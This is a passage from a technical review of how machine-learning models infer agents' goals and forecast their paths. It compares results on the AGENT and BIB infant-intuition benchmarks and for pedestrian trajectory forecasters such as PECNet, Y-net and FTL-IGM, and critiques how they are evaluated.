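ToMnet-G fails differently on Type 2.5, an action-efficiency trial. The goal is obvious, and in the surprising video the agent passes straight through a wall. After training on the other four types of this scenario, ToMnet-G scored 0.05 on this one. In 95% of pairs, it rated walking through the wall as less surprising than getting past it properly. In the four training types, the obstacle has disappeared, moved out of the way, shrunk, or gained a door or bridge, so a fairly straight path is usually a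 good prediction. The network seems to have learned this pattern instead of learning that walls are solid.

ToMnet-G scored 1.00 on type 2.5 when its training included that type. It scored 0.85 even when trained only on the other three scenarios, which had no action-efficiency trials. But that version scored only 0.35 on type 2.1, where the obstacle disappears and the agent should go straight. Neither version computed the route from the scene, and the second may have been trained on so many agents getting over obstacles that it predicted a detour even when nothing was in the way.

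Types 1.1 and 2.5 each fail a different one of the two conditions for transfer. In type 1.1, the character embedding does not encode the agent's preference, while in type 2.5, the behavior generator produces the wrong behavior when the goal is clear. Overall accuracy does not distinguish these failures.

BIPaCK did worst on type 2.3, where the agent meets a smaller wall than before and jumps over it. With the whole scenario held out, it scored 0.75 on this type, because a poorly estimated cost function sometimes led it to predict that the agent would walk around the wall. The inverse planner's main weakness was therefore in the part it learned from data. The familiarization videos still helped, since without them its accuracy would have dropped by a further 10 to 15%.

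People and ToMnet-G also had trouble with different trials. Across trial types, the correlation between ToMnet-G's accuracy and people's was 0.06, compared with 0.55 for BIPaCK.

### BIB: learning skills separately

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) uses simpler scenes and much more training data than AGENT. Simple shapes move around a grid seen from above, and eight familiarization trials precede each test. The 28,000 training episodes teach skills separately, and the tests require the observer to combine them. For example, agents in the training episodes move around barriers to reach a single object, or choose between two objects next to them, but never have to cross the grid to reach the object they prefer.

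The tests cover five abilities. The observer has to recognize that an agent prefers an object rather than a place, that another agent may prefer something else, and that an agent may settle for its second choice when walls enclose its first. It also has to expect agents to move efficiently unless they have moved inefficiently before, and to fetch a key only when a removable barrier blocks their way.

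Gandhi and colleagues tested three learned baselines. BC-MLP and BC-RNN use behavior cloning to predict the agent's next move, while Video-RNN predicts the next frame of the video. None has a variable designated as the goal, but all three compute an embedding of the agent from the familiarization trials, as ToMnet does. Testing them therefore tests unlabeled embeddings as well as direct prediction.

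In the preference test, the preferred object stays in roughly the same place during familiarization and then swaps places with the other object. BC-MLP scored 26%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because it had encoded where the agent went instead of which object it went to. This is the "goes left" mistake from the corridor, but here it occurred even though the training data included agents following their preferred object to different places. The two recurrent networks scored 48%. In about 70% of trials, they predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whichever one it had preferred before.

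Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the recurrent networks may have failed because they could not cope with the longer episodes in the test. In the training trials about preferences, the objects are so close to the agent that each episode is very short.

The baselines did much better at predicting routes. In the path-control test, where a barrier moves or disappears, they scored between 93% and 99%. The three networks scored only between 47% and 63% when the agent had to remove a barrier with a key. In training such a barrier encloses the agent, but in the test it encloses the object, so only the arrangement of familiar parts is new.

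### HBToM: priors over preference and efficiency

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) applies inverse planning to BIB. Its model, HBToM, gives each agent two lasting traits: a preference θ, the probability that it will choose each object, and an efficiency β, the rationality parameter of a Boltzmann-rational planner. On every trial, the agent draws a goal from θ and follows a policy for reaching it. The model is hierarchical because it infers both the agent's goal on each trial and the traits that persist across trials.

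The prior over θ is a Dirichlet distribution, so learning a preference means counting choices. Suppose the prior adds one imaginary choice of each object. After eight trials in which the agent goes to blue, the predicted probability of blue is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.9. If the agent then goes to red, the probability that its goal is red rises from 0.1 to nearly 1. HBToM uses this change, about 0.9, as one of its three measures of surprise. Going to blue would change the probability by only about 0.1. For a new agent, the predicted probability of each object is 0.5, so both choices are equally surprising, as BIB requires when the observer has never seen the agent before.

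Efficiency works in a similar way. Baker had to set β for each experiment, whereas HBToM infers it for each agent. An agent that wanders for eight trials gets a low β, so more wandering in the ninth is not surprising. The other two measures of surprise are how much the inferred efficiency changes and how badly the model as a whole explains what the agent just did.

HBToM scored 99.7% on the preference test and above 94% on every other test. The baselines matched or beat it on a few tests that involve only an efficient route to an obvious goal. In path control, for example, Video-RNN scored 99.2% and HBToM 94.9%. It seems a network can learn to predict routes in this kind of grid about as well as a planner can compute them.

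The near-perfect scores depend on extensive work by the modelers. HBToM gets object positions from a symbolic description of the scene, and its rules of movement include how keys and locks work. Another rule removes inaccessible objects from the agent's options before it chooses a goal, which nearly gives the model the answer to the inaccessible-goal test. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also used synthetic data to tune the classifiers that convert surprise into a plausibility rating. In *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023) describe those data as similar to the test set and decline to compare their own model with HBToM for this reason.

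### Later networks on BIB

Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, trained a video transformer (VT) on BIB. The VT takes raw video and compares the image patches that change most, using attention, which lets a network relate any part of a scene to any other. Bortoletto and colleagues built IRENE, which receives each scene as a graph of objects and their spatial relations. A transformer then summarizes the familiarization trials in a context vector, which serves the same purpose as ToMnet's character embedding.

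The table gives accuracy in percent. For the networks, the surprise rating is the largest prediction error in the test trial.

| Test | HBToM | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN | VT | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 99.7 | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 |
| Multiple agents | 99.2 | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 |
| Inaccessible goal | 99.7 | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
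| Efficiency: path control | 94.9 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| Efficiency: time control | 97.2 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Efficiency: irrational agent | 96.6 | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 34.1 | 85.7 |
| Key: no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 78.4 |
| Key: barrier not in the way | 97.0 | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 91.9 | 52.4 |
| Key: barrier blocks the object | 99.7 | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 |

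VT raised the best learned score on the preference test from 48% to 81%, which cut the gap to HBToM from 51 points to 19. IRENE cut the gap from 49 points to 24 on multiple agents and from 37 to 16 on blocking barriers. But each model still scores close to chance on the test where the other improved most.

VT's gain on preferences looks real, but VT doesn't accumulate evidence as HBToM does, since it did almost as well with one familiarization trial as with eight. In about half the cases, the patch that most affected its prediction came from the last two frames of the familiarization trial, when the agent has already reached its object. Hein and Diepold could recover the positions of agents, goals and keys from VT's internal activations with simple linear models. VT therefore carries information about the goal without having a separate variable for it, although this experiment doesn't show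 how much its predictions depend on that information.

VT had also learned shortcuts for the key tests. In training, the key is always right next to the agent, so the agent's first step is onto the key. In 47% of test cases, VT predicted a first step at least partly onto the key, even though the key was usually far away. It also often predicted that the barrier would vanish toward the end of the episode even if the agent hadn't used the key, because in training the barrier is always gone by the time the agent reaches its object. Many of its answers were still right, because a predictor only has to rate the surprising video as more surprising than the expected one.

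IRENE's results are harder to interpret. Bortoletto and colleagues say that it connects preferences to particular agents and relies less on heuristics such as heading straight for the object. The first claim is doubtful, because IRENE scores at chance on the preference test. They also tested a version whose graph recorded directions only between adjacent things, which left many nodes, including the agent's, unconnected. This version scored 98% on the multiple-agents test and 32% on path control. A network that can't predict a simple route is unlikely to be inferring each agent's preferences. The multiple-agents test may contain an easier cue, since the new agent appears only in the expected video.

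The barrier results have a similar problem. IRENE scored 84% when the barrier blocked the object but 52% when it stood harmlessly to one side. A model that had learned what barriers do should pass both tests. IRENE may just have switched from predicting that the agent goes to the object to predicting that it goes to the key. When Bortoletto and colleagues left the key episodes out of training, IRENE's score with a harmless barrier rose to 93%, and its average over all the tests barely changed.

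High scores on BIB don't always mean that a model reasons like an infant. In 2023 Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues tested 11-month-olds on BIB. The infants expected agents to pursue objects rather than places and to act efficiently. But in Hein and Diepold's account of the data, the infants showed no clear expectation in the tests with inaccessible goals and keys, and they expected even a previously inefficient agent to be efficient in a new environment. On this last point, HBToM's 97% shows close agreement with the expectations of BIB's designers, while VT's 34% is closer to the infants' responses.

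There are fewer later results on AGENT. In December 2023, Bortoletto and colleagues wrote that no other paper had evaluated a model on it, probably because its designers had not released code for the benchmark or the models. Bortoletto's group had tried to reproduce the published results from the paper alone and found it extremely difficult. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024) tests whether vision-language models understand intentions, using a mix of cartoons like those in AGENT and ambiguous real-life situations. Because of this mix, its results are not comparable with the 2021 figures.

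*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) still lists VT, IRENE and HBToM as the models for BIB. Other researchers have moved on to new tests, such as the benchmark that *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and Dillon, 2024) introduced.

The scores for learned models therefore date from 2021 to 2023 and come from small networks trained from scratch. VT has 772,162 parameters, and Hein and Diepold trained it for six passes through the data. We can't infer from these scores how well the large multimodal models of 2026 would do.

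### What carried the transfer

The experiments don't show that predictors need an explicit goal to cope with new situations, because BIPaCK and HBToM had several advantages besides explicit goals. The modelers gave them the environment's dynamics, a planner and the assumption that goals are objects. HBToM also had an exact description of each scene, while the BIB baselines had to extract this information from images.

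An exact description of the scene matters least. ToMnet-G had one in AGENT, and IRENE's graphs include the type, position, color and shape of everything in BIB, yet IRENE performed at chance on preferences.

The assumption about objects probably explains much of HBToM's 99.7%. After eight trials in which the agent goes to a blue object on the left, "wants blue" and "wants to be on the left" fit the record about equally well. Planning can't distinguish them, because both imply almost the same route. HBToM infers "wants blue" because its list of possible goals contains only objects. If the list also included places, HBToM's prediction after the swap would depend largely on which kind of goal the prior favored. BC-MLP had to learn any preference for objects from data, and it learned to favor places instead.

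For type 2.5 in AGENT, the goal is clear, so BIPaCK's advantage over ToMnet-G must come from the planner or the dynamics. The scores can't separate the two, because BIPaCK's planner avoids walls only if the physics engine makes them solid. A more informative experiment would give ToMnet-G the preferred object directly and keep its learned generator. Another would keep the character embedding but use a planner to turn it into a path. The published comparisons include neither experiment.

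The models also differed in how much training data they had. ToMnet trained on millions of samples, while ToMnet-G had 1,920 trials in a much more complicated world. *AGENT* states that training from scratch on its dataset alone will not work, and recommends built-in structure or additional training data. Its comparison therefore shows that inverse planning generalizes better from very few examples, but not that a learned model would fail with enough data. Lack of data is a weaker explanation for the baselines' failure on BIB. They had 28,000 episodes and learned the training tasks well, but still failed to combine what they had learned.

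Treger and Ullman come closer to testing a single ingredient. They showed networks three pictures of an actor with two objects, and the objects swap places in the third. A person or a hand goes to the same object as before, while a suitcase or other inanimate thing goes to the same place. The network has to predict whether the actor will go left or right. One network received only the identity and location of everything in the pictures, and it reached about 80% accuracy with 320 training examples and 87% with 1,280. Another network also received a label for each actor, animate or inanimate, and was always right with either amount of data.

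The labels had no meaning for the network at first, so it had to learn what each implied. They also helped with new actors in a five-picture version, where earlier pictures already showed which rule the actor followed. The network without labels reached only 65% on these actors, while Treger and Ullman report perfect accuracy with labels. One well-chosen variable can therefore make a large difference without any planner. But the label practically determines which rule applies, and both rules end in a choice between left and right. In AGENT's type 2.5, the network already has a clear goal but lacks a way to get past the wall.

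## PECNet and its successors: guess the endpoint, then the path

ToMnet's character embedding can contain anything that helps prediction, which makes it hard to tell whether it represents a goal. Many forecasters of pedestrian movement use a variable with a fixed meaning instead. They first predict a person's endpoint, the position the person will have reached when the forecast period ends, and then predict a path to it. Mangalam, Girase and colleagues (2020), in *It is not the Journey but the Destination*, introduced PECNet (Predicted Endpoint Conditioned Network), which later forecasters often use as a baseline. From 3.2 seconds of a walk seen from above, PECNet predicts the next 4.8 seconds:

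p(path|past) = Σ_e q(e|past) p(path|past,e)

This has the same form as the learned goal-variable model, with the endpoint e in place of z. The second factor is the behavior generator.

### Sampling an endpoint

Suppose a person approaching a T-junction is equally likely to end up 5 meters to the left of it or 5 meters to the right. A network that outputs a single position and minimizes its squared error will predict the midpoint, where the person never ends up. It does this because the midpoint is always 5 meters off, for a squared error of 25, while always predicting "left" would give 0 half the time and 100 the other half, which averages 50.

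PECNet avoids this with a conditional variational autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code. A variational autoencoder draws the code z at random from a normal distribution N(μ,σ), and training penalizes departures of that distribution from a standard normal, as with ToMnet's embedding under the information bottleneck. After training, decoding a random draw from the standard normal therefore produces something that resembles the training data. "Conditional" means that the decoder also receives context, here the past path. At the junction, positive codes might decode to left turns and negative codes to right turns.

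During training, the encoder receives the past path and the true endpoint. The decoder reconstructs the endpoint as ê, and a path network uses ê, the past path and the movements of nearby people to predict the positions in between. The loss is

L = λ₁ D_KL(N(μ,σ)‖N(0,I)) + λ₂‖ê − e‖² + ‖ŷ − y‖²

where y is the true path and ŷ the predicted one. The first term is the penalty on the code. At test time the true endpoint is unknown, so PECNet draws z at random and decodes it together with the past path.

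The path network never receives the true endpoint, even in training. When Mangalam and colleagues trained it on true endpoints instead, the average error rose from 9.96 to 10.87 pixels. They attribute the increase to the two halves of the network no longer training together, because path errors then don't affect how the network learns to predict endpoints.

### Twenty guesses

Researchers usually report two errors. The average displacement error is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions along the path, and the final displacement error is the distance at the endpoint. For forecasters that sample, researchers normally draw K predictions, often 20, and score only the best one.

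At the junction, a single random guess is wrong half the time, by 10 meters, so its average error is 5 meters, the same as for always guessing the midpoint. With two guesses, both are wrong a quarter of the time, so the better one is off by 2.5 meters on average. With 20, all of them are wrong only about once in a million cases, so the error is practically zero, even though the forecaster still can't predict the turn better than chance. A forecaster that wrongly gave "left" a probability of only 20% would still include a left turn in 98.8% of its sets of 20. Best-of-K error therefore measures whether the guesses cover the possibilities, but it is a poor measure of whether their probabilities are right.

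On the Stanford Drone Dataset, videos of people on a university campus, the best of PECNet's 20 predictions had an average error of 9.96 pixels and a final error of 15.88, compared with 12.60 and 22.30 for the best earlier method. On ETH/UCY, five sets of recordings from four outdoor scenes, PECNet averaged 0.29 and 0.48 meters, compared with 0.49 and 0.97.

With a single guess, PECNet's average error on the drone data rises to 22.85 pixels. Keeping the random code near the center of its distribution lowers this to 17.29. Postnikov, Gamayunov and Ferrer (2022), in *Conditioned Human Trajectory Prediction using Iterative Attention Blocks*, report 19.70 for a straight line that continues the person's last step. They list PECNet at 37.70 with one guess, much worse than Mangalam and colleagues' figure, perhaps because the two papers used different sampling settings. Either way, a robot that has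 to act on one prediction would gain little from using PECNet instead of a straight line.

Mangalam and colleagues also trained a version that received the true endpoint, which tests the path generator by itself. Its average error was still 8.24 pixels, so most of the error that remains after picking the best of 20 guesses comes from the path.

In another test, the researchers had PECNet first predict an earlier position instead of the last one. The error in that prediction grew as the chosen position got later, up to about the seventh of the twelve future positions, then leveled off and even fell slightly. They take this as confirmation that people are drawn toward a destination, but the inference seems very weak because the recording stops after 4.8 seconds whether or not the person has arrived anywhere.

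### Goal-GAN's separate modules

PECNet receives no image of the scene, so its predictions can't account for walls. *Goal-GAN* (Dendorfer, Ošep and Leal-Taixé, 2020) uses an image both to predict the endpoint and to build the path. Its goal module takes an overhead image and the person's past motion, and gives each cell of a grid a probability of being the endpoint. The routing module then builds a path to a sampled cell one step at a time. At each step, it receives the remaining distance to the endpoint and the part of the image around the person, which lets it react to obstacles. One loss term penalizes paths that end far from the sampled endpoint. Another comes from a second network that learns to distinguish predicted paths from real ones, which makes Goal-GAN a generative adversarial network (GAN).

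Dendorfer and colleagues simulated 250 walks through two crossroads on a campus map. They compared Goal-GAN with a GAN that had the same image but no goal module, allowing ten guesses each. At least one of Goal-GAN's guesses ended within 2 meters of the true endpoint in 92% of cases, compared with 85% for the other network. About 89% of its paths stayed on the walkways, compared with 79%. All the walks took place in the same scene, so the results show that a goal module helps cover the options at a familiar junction, but not that the routing module would work at an unfamiliar one.

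### The same network with and without endpoints

*Goal-driven Self-Attentive Recurrent Networks for Trajectory Prediction*, by Chiara, Coscia and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the effect of the endpoint step than comparisons between different forecasters, where the rest of the network differs too. Its base network, SAR, predicts each position from the earlier ones and adds random noise to vary its guesses. Goal-SAR adds a goal module to SAR that supplies a sampled endpoint. Both networks get 20 guesses.

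| Test data | SAR, average / final error | Goal-SAR, average / final error |
|---|---|---|
| ETH/UCY, sets left out of training (meters) | 0.25 / 0.51 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| Stanford Drone Dataset, scenes left out of training (pixels) | 10.73 / 18.66 | 7.75 / 11.83 |
| inD, intersections also used in training (meters) | 0.39 / 0.80 | 0.31 / 0.54 |

The goal module reduced the final error on left-out ETH/UCY sets by 43%, and it helped on all five of them.

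However, the module adds more than an endpoint. It receives a map of surfaces such as pavement, road and trees, which SAR lacks. It also draws 10,000 endpoints and groups them into 20 clusters to spread out its guesses. *From Goals, Waypoints & Paths To Long Term Human Trajectory Forecasting* (Mangalam, An and colleagues, 2020) introduced this clustering for its forecaster, Y-net. In Y-net's 30-second forecasts, the clustering alone reduced the final error by 23% on the drone data and 26% on inD. A good part of Goal-SAR's gain may therefore come from how it places its 20 guesses.

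*TrajPRed* (Zhou, AlRegib and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger gain. On the held-out ETH scene, adding endpoints reduced the final error from 2.42 to 0.83 meters. But the error without endpoints is for a single prediction, while the error with endpoints is for the best of 20. At the T-junction, the same comparison would show a large gain even for a forecaster that knew nothing more about the person.

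In driving, predicting the endpoint first helps only a little when both versions get the same number of guesses. Aydemir, Akan and Güney (2022), in *Trajectory Forecasting on Temporal Graphs*, allowed six guesses and found that it reduced the final error from 1.14 to 1.08 meters. Modeling how the traffic scene changes over time had already reduced the error from 1.32 to 1.18. In *GC-GAT* (2025), goal proposals also improved vehicle forecasts, but attention to the road and surrounding traffic improved them more, and the combination worked best. Lanes already restrict where a car can go, so predicting an endpoint probably adds less.

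The rest of the network can also matter more than the endpoint step. Goal-GAN's errors on ETH/UCY were 0.43 and 0.85 meters, well above those of SAR, which has no endpoint step.

### What a left-out scene tests

On ETH/UCY, researchers train on four sets of recordings and test on the fifth. The test location is usually new to the network, although two of the five sets were recorded in the same place. But as Mangalam and colleagues point out, few objects in these scenes block anyone's path. The network mostly has to transfer what it learned about how people move, such as how fast they walk and how they avoid each other. In the corridor example from the first section, this would be like testing only on open corridors, where a generator could do well without having learned to go around a wall.

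A straight line is hard to beat on some of these scenes. In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, a linear model had a final error of 0.72 meters on the Hotel scene, which was left out of training. A standard recurrent network had an error of 1.91 meters, and even the best of 20 guesses from Social GAN, an earlier forecaster, had an error of 1.61. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, found that assuming constant velocity could outperform the best neural networks of the time. They conclude that networks learn priors about their training environments that make them generalize worse. An endpoint predictor could easily learn such priors. For example, it could learn that people turn right after a certain distance without learning that there was a door on the right.

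The drone scenes contain roundabouts and crossroads, so holding some scenes out of training better tests whether a forecaster can use a new layout. Y-net predicts endpoints on an image labeled by surface type. On 30-second forecasts in held-out scenes, its final error was 66.7 pixels, compared with 118.1 for a PECNet retrained for the same period. At a held-out inD intersection, the errors were 21.1 for Y-net and 33.0 for PECNet. Surface labels probably help in new places, at least when those places have the same kinds of paths and roads.

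Forecasting on a new dataset is much harder. In *Human Trajectory Forecasting with Explainable Behavioral Uncertainty* (2023), Y-net's final error on the drone data was 51.4 pixels after training on ETH/UCY, compared with 11.9 after training on drone data. Another forecaster, NSP-SFM, stayed at 10.6. It models people as pulled toward a goal and pushed away from obstacles and other people. The modelers chose the form of these forces, and a network learns their strengths.

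The experiment is good evidence that Y-net transfers poorly between datasets, but weaker evidence about why NSP-SFM transfers better. Hand-written structure seems to have transferred where a learned generator didn't, as with the inverse planners on AGENT and BIB. But NSP-SFM's forces alone can't explain why its final error didn't change, because according to *GDTS* (2023), it also relies on a learned goal network similar to Y-net's, and realistic forces can't correct a badly wrong endpoint.

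### Endpoints in recent forecasters

*Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes goal-conditioning as one of four main strategies. Goal-conditioning produces structured paths that are easy to interpret, but a forecast can only be as reliable as the estimated goal. The other three strategies are to predict all positions at once, to predict them one at a time (which lets errors accumulate), or to correct a rough first forecast.

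Several newer forecasters keep the endpoint but use it differently. *Intention-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) predicts several endpoints to capture a person's long-term intent, then uses only the one with the highest confidence score. *SKETCH* (2026) forecasts ship routes using a key point ahead. To separate navigational intent from the details of motion, it trains the path network on true key points, the option that worked worse for PECNet.

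*Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) loosens the constraint the most. Its network updates forecasts as new observations arrive and uses previously predicted endpoints only as context. If the latest movement points elsewhere, the new forecast can depart from the old endpoint, so an early mistake need not persist.

### Why an endpoint is not a lasting goal

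The usual argument for conditioning on a goal, made in *GDTS*, is that goals seldom change during the forecast period. That may well be true of goals, but an endpoint is part of the behavior to be predicted, not a cause of it. Suppose a woman is walking at 1.3 meters per second to a library 200 meters away. Her goal is the library throughout, but her endpoint is 6 meters ahead in a 4.8-second forecast and 39 meters ahead in a 30-second one, and it changes if she stops to answer her phone.

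PECNet's forecast period is also built into the network, so Mangalam and colleagues had to retrain it for each longer period they tested. When they instead ran a five-second version repeatedly to cover 30 seconds, its average error on the drone data was 261 pixels, compared with 72 for the retrained version.

The goal doesn't have to be the last position, either. *Stepwise Goal-Driven Networks for Trajectory Prediction* (2021) treats goals as changing over time and estimates a "goal" for every future time step. These steps are a thirtieth of a second apart, so the goals together amount to a rough forecast of the path. On one set of videos filmed from cars, using all 45 goals reduced the squared error at 1.5 seconds by about 10% compared with using only the last.

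*Back to the Future* (2026) applies the same method to particles and falling objects, which have endpoints but no goals. It uses a variational autoencoder to predict where they end up, then fills in their motion. Of the 25 test samples with the largest endpoint errors, 21 were also in the worst quarter for error over the whole trajectory. An endpoint can therefore be useful just because it narrows down the path, whatever caused the movement.

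An endpoint also doesn't transfer to another map the way a preference does. In the corridor, the agent that wanted red had an endpoint three steps to the left. After the objects trade places, "wants red" still predicts the agent's path correctly, but "three steps to the left" doesn't. PECNet carries nothing over, since it draws a new code for every forecast and keeps no record of a person between walks. An endpoint meets the first of the two conditions for transfer only trivially, because its coordinates keep their meaning but never described what the person wanted.

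A car's navigation route is closer to a real goal than an endpoint is, because it remains valid from one forecast to the next. In *From Prediction to Planning With Goal Conditioned Lane Graph Traversals*, Hallgarten, Stoll and Zell (2023) gave a forecaster the route of the car it was predicting. Ruling out lanes that left the route reduced the average error from 1.82 to 1.59 meters without retraining, even though most of the test situations didn't depend on the route. But the route was supplied as input, and a pedestrian's destination would have to be inferred.

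### HiVAE's layers of belief, desire and intention

Doering and colleagues tested HiVAE, a network designed to infer a person's destination, on a campus graph of 3,185 nodes. They simulated 100 people who each had their own preferences among places and always took the shortest route. From part of a walk and the graph, HiVAE computes a "belief" variable, then a "desire" variable that depends on the belief, then an "intention" variable that depends on both. A final layer converts all three into a probability for every node.

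The training loss rewards only correct destinations and accurate reconstructions, so nothing in training ties the layers to mental states. The model predicted better with three layers than with one or two, but this could also be because a deeper network can fit more complicated patterns.

After a quarter of a walk, HiVAE's Brier score was 0.10, far better than ToMnet's 0.86. It was still 0.10 after 95% of the walk, which is odd because seeing nearly the whole route should improve the prediction. Either the first quarter almost determines the destination, which is unlikely given every other model's poor scores, or HiVAE exploits some regularity in the simulated data.

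The researchers also had each agent pass near its least preferred place on the way to its favorite. HiVAE kept giving the nearby place a low probability, which they attribute to what the model had learned about the agent's past preferences. But they also state that HiVAE treats all agents identically, so it can't account for a particular agent's preferences.

In a third test, the agents' preferences changed, and HiVAE's error rose by only 0.02 to 0.03. The inverse planner's error near the end of the walk rose from 0.42 to 1.26, although the researchers had expected it to be unaffected because it uses only the current walk. The new walks probably differed from the old ones in more than preferences, which makes HiVAE's stability hard to interpret.

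HiVAE predicts a destination, which is closer to a goal than PECNet's endpoint because it doesn't depend on the length of the forecast. But HiVAE learns a separate embedding for every node of one campus and outputs a list of those nodes, so neither the embeddings nor the output would apply to another campus. HiVAE also has no behavior generator, so it can predict that someone is going to the library but not which way they will walk.

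## FTL-IGM: inferring a new goal by inverting a learned generator

A behavior generator predicts behavior from a goal. Researchers can also invert it by searching for the goal that best explains observed behavior, as inverse planning does with a hand-specified planner. *Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* (Netanyahu, Du and colleagues, 2024) does this with a generator trained on data. Its method, FTL-IGM, trains a network to generate behavior from a labeled "concept", freezes the network's weights, and then finds the concept that best fits a few demonstrations of a new task.

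The concept is the method's goal variable, though it doesn't always represent a goal. In some experiments it represents an object to reach, and in others a way of moving, such as jumping jacks, or a traffic situation, such as a roundabout.

### Training the generator and running it backward

Each training example pairs a sequence of states with a short English label, such as "go to red object". The language model T5 converts the label into a vector c. The generator learns to produce the rest of the sequence from c and a starting state s₀.

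The generator is a diffusion model, which, like ToMCAT's, produces a sequence by removing noise step by step. During training, the computer adds random noise to a recorded sequence and the network estimates what the noise was. Training adjusts the weights θ to minimize

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, s₀)‖²

where ε is the added noise, x_t is the sequence after t rounds of noise, and ε_θ is the network's estimate. (The network also receives t.)

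In a tenth of the training cases, a blank concept ∅ replaces the label, so the network also learns to estimate the noise without task information. The difference between its estimates with the real concept and with the blank one is the concept's effect. A technique called guidance multiplies this difference by a weight ω and adds the result to the blank-concept estimate, so weights above 1 exaggerate the effect. For example, if the estimate is 0.5 with the blank concept and 0.3 with the real one, a weight of 1.6 gives 0.5 + 1.6 × (0.3 − 0.5) = 0.18.

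To learn a new concept, the researchers keep θ fixed and minimize the same kind of error by changing the concept. They usually fit two concepts at once, each with its own weight:

min over c₁, c₂ of ‖ε − (ε_θ(x_t, ∅, s₀) + Σ_k ω_k [ε_θ(x_t, c_k, s₀) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅, s₀)])‖²

Here x_t is a noisy version of a demonstration. The concepts start at random values, and gradient descent adjusts them to reduce the error. The weights ω_k can be fixed in advance or learned in the same way.

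Suppose an agent in the corridor demonstrates a walk to an object three steps to its right, and noise of 0.5 shifts the final position from 3 to 3.5. If the concept leads the generator to the object on the right, the network estimates the noise at 0.5 and makes no error. If the concept leads to the object on the left, at −3, the network estimates the noise at 6.5, for a squared error of 36. (Real diffusion models also rescale these numbers.) Gradient descent therefore moves the concept toward one that leads to the object on the right. With several demonstrations in which the objects change places, only a concept that leads to the object the agent walks to, wherever it is, keeps the error low.

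### What replaces Bayes' rule

Inverse planning and FTL-IGM both score a goal by how probable it makes the observed behavior:

- Inverse planning: P(g|D) ∝ P(g) Π_t π_plan(a_t|s_t,g,E)
- FTL-IGM: ĉ = argmax_c Σ_i log p_θ(τ_i|c,s₀ᵢ)

Here τ_i is the i-th demonstration and s₀ᵢ is its starting state. The noise error replaces the log-probability, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model. The learned generator p_θ replaces the planner, so nobody has to write down the dynamics or assume how rational the agent is.

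FTL-IGM also drops the prior and the list of candidate goals. It searches a continuous space, so it can find a concept that had no label in training. However, it returns only one best concept, with no probabilities attached, however weak the evidence is. The inverse planner, by contrast, still gave the blue object a probability of 0.12 after the corridor agent with β = 0.5 took two steps left.

ToMnet's character net computes an embedding in one pass, whereas FTL-IGM's search can take one to two hours per concept. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) supports searching anyway, arguing that new combinations of familiar parts are easier to handle by inverting a generator. For images, a trained encoder can recover a generator's input in familiar cases, but unfamiliar images need another method, such as gradient search. Whether the argument holds for behavior is an open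 question.

Inverting a learned policy to find another agent's goal predates FTL-IGM. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) describes game-playing agents trained with a policy that takes a goal as input. To infer another player's goal, an agent runs its own policy from that player's position and adjusts the goal input until the policy's output matches the player's moves. In three grid games with three to five possible goals, this method found the right goal in about 60 to 80% of episodes.

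One of the games rewarded players for collecting coins in their own or their partner's color and penalized them for collecting a third color. Agents trained to predict their partner's next move, with no goal variable, were right about half the time but collected the partner's color no more often than the penalized one. Agents that inferred a goal told the two colors apart. This is good evidence that an explicit goal can be more useful than a prediction of the next move, although every goal came from a list the policy had trained on.

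### New relations and new layouts

FTL-IGM's simplest test uses three shapes on a plane. The generator was trained on about 11,000 arrangements, each labeled with one relation between two shapes, "right of" or "above". FTL-IGM then had to learn other relations from five examples each. When a new relation combined two training relations, 90% of the generated arrangements were correct. For five new relations that did not combine training relations, the average was 82%.

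This average combines very different results. Four of the five relations put one shape diagonally above and to the right of another, which is roughly between the two relations used in training. The fifth put all three shapes on a circle of a certain size, and accuracy fell to 44%. Given the overall average, the four diagonals must have averaged a little over 90%. Netanyahu and colleagues think the circle was too far from the training concepts. These are new goals, but the generator only has to produce a final arrangement, so the test involves no route or obstacles.

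For navigation, the researchers adapted scenes from *AGENT*. An agent starts between two objects and goes to one of them. The training labels contained a single attribute, such as "red" or "bowl", while the new goals combined two, such as the red bowl. The "new initial states" test actually tests new layouts, because the agent always starts in the same place and only the objects vary.

After five demonstrations, FTL-IGM headed for the right object in 73% of new layouts with the guidance weight fixed at 1.6. In an ablation with learned weights, it scored 67% on the same test. In both cases, a path counts as correct if it ends closer to the target than it began, so choosing an object at random would score about 50%.

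A predictor could score 73% without having learned the whole goal. The wrong object always shares one attribute with the target. If the target is a red bowl, and the wrong object is a red cone in half the scenes and a green bowl in the other half, an agent whose goal is any bowl will choose correctly in the first half and guess in the second, averaging 75%.

The FTL-IGM paper's analysis, which generated paths from each of the two learned concepts separately, suggests that this happened with some goals. For "yellow cube", each concept led to the cube about 80% of the time but to the yellow object only 40% and 32% of the time. For "yellow bowl", one concept mostly captured the color and the other mostly captured the shape.

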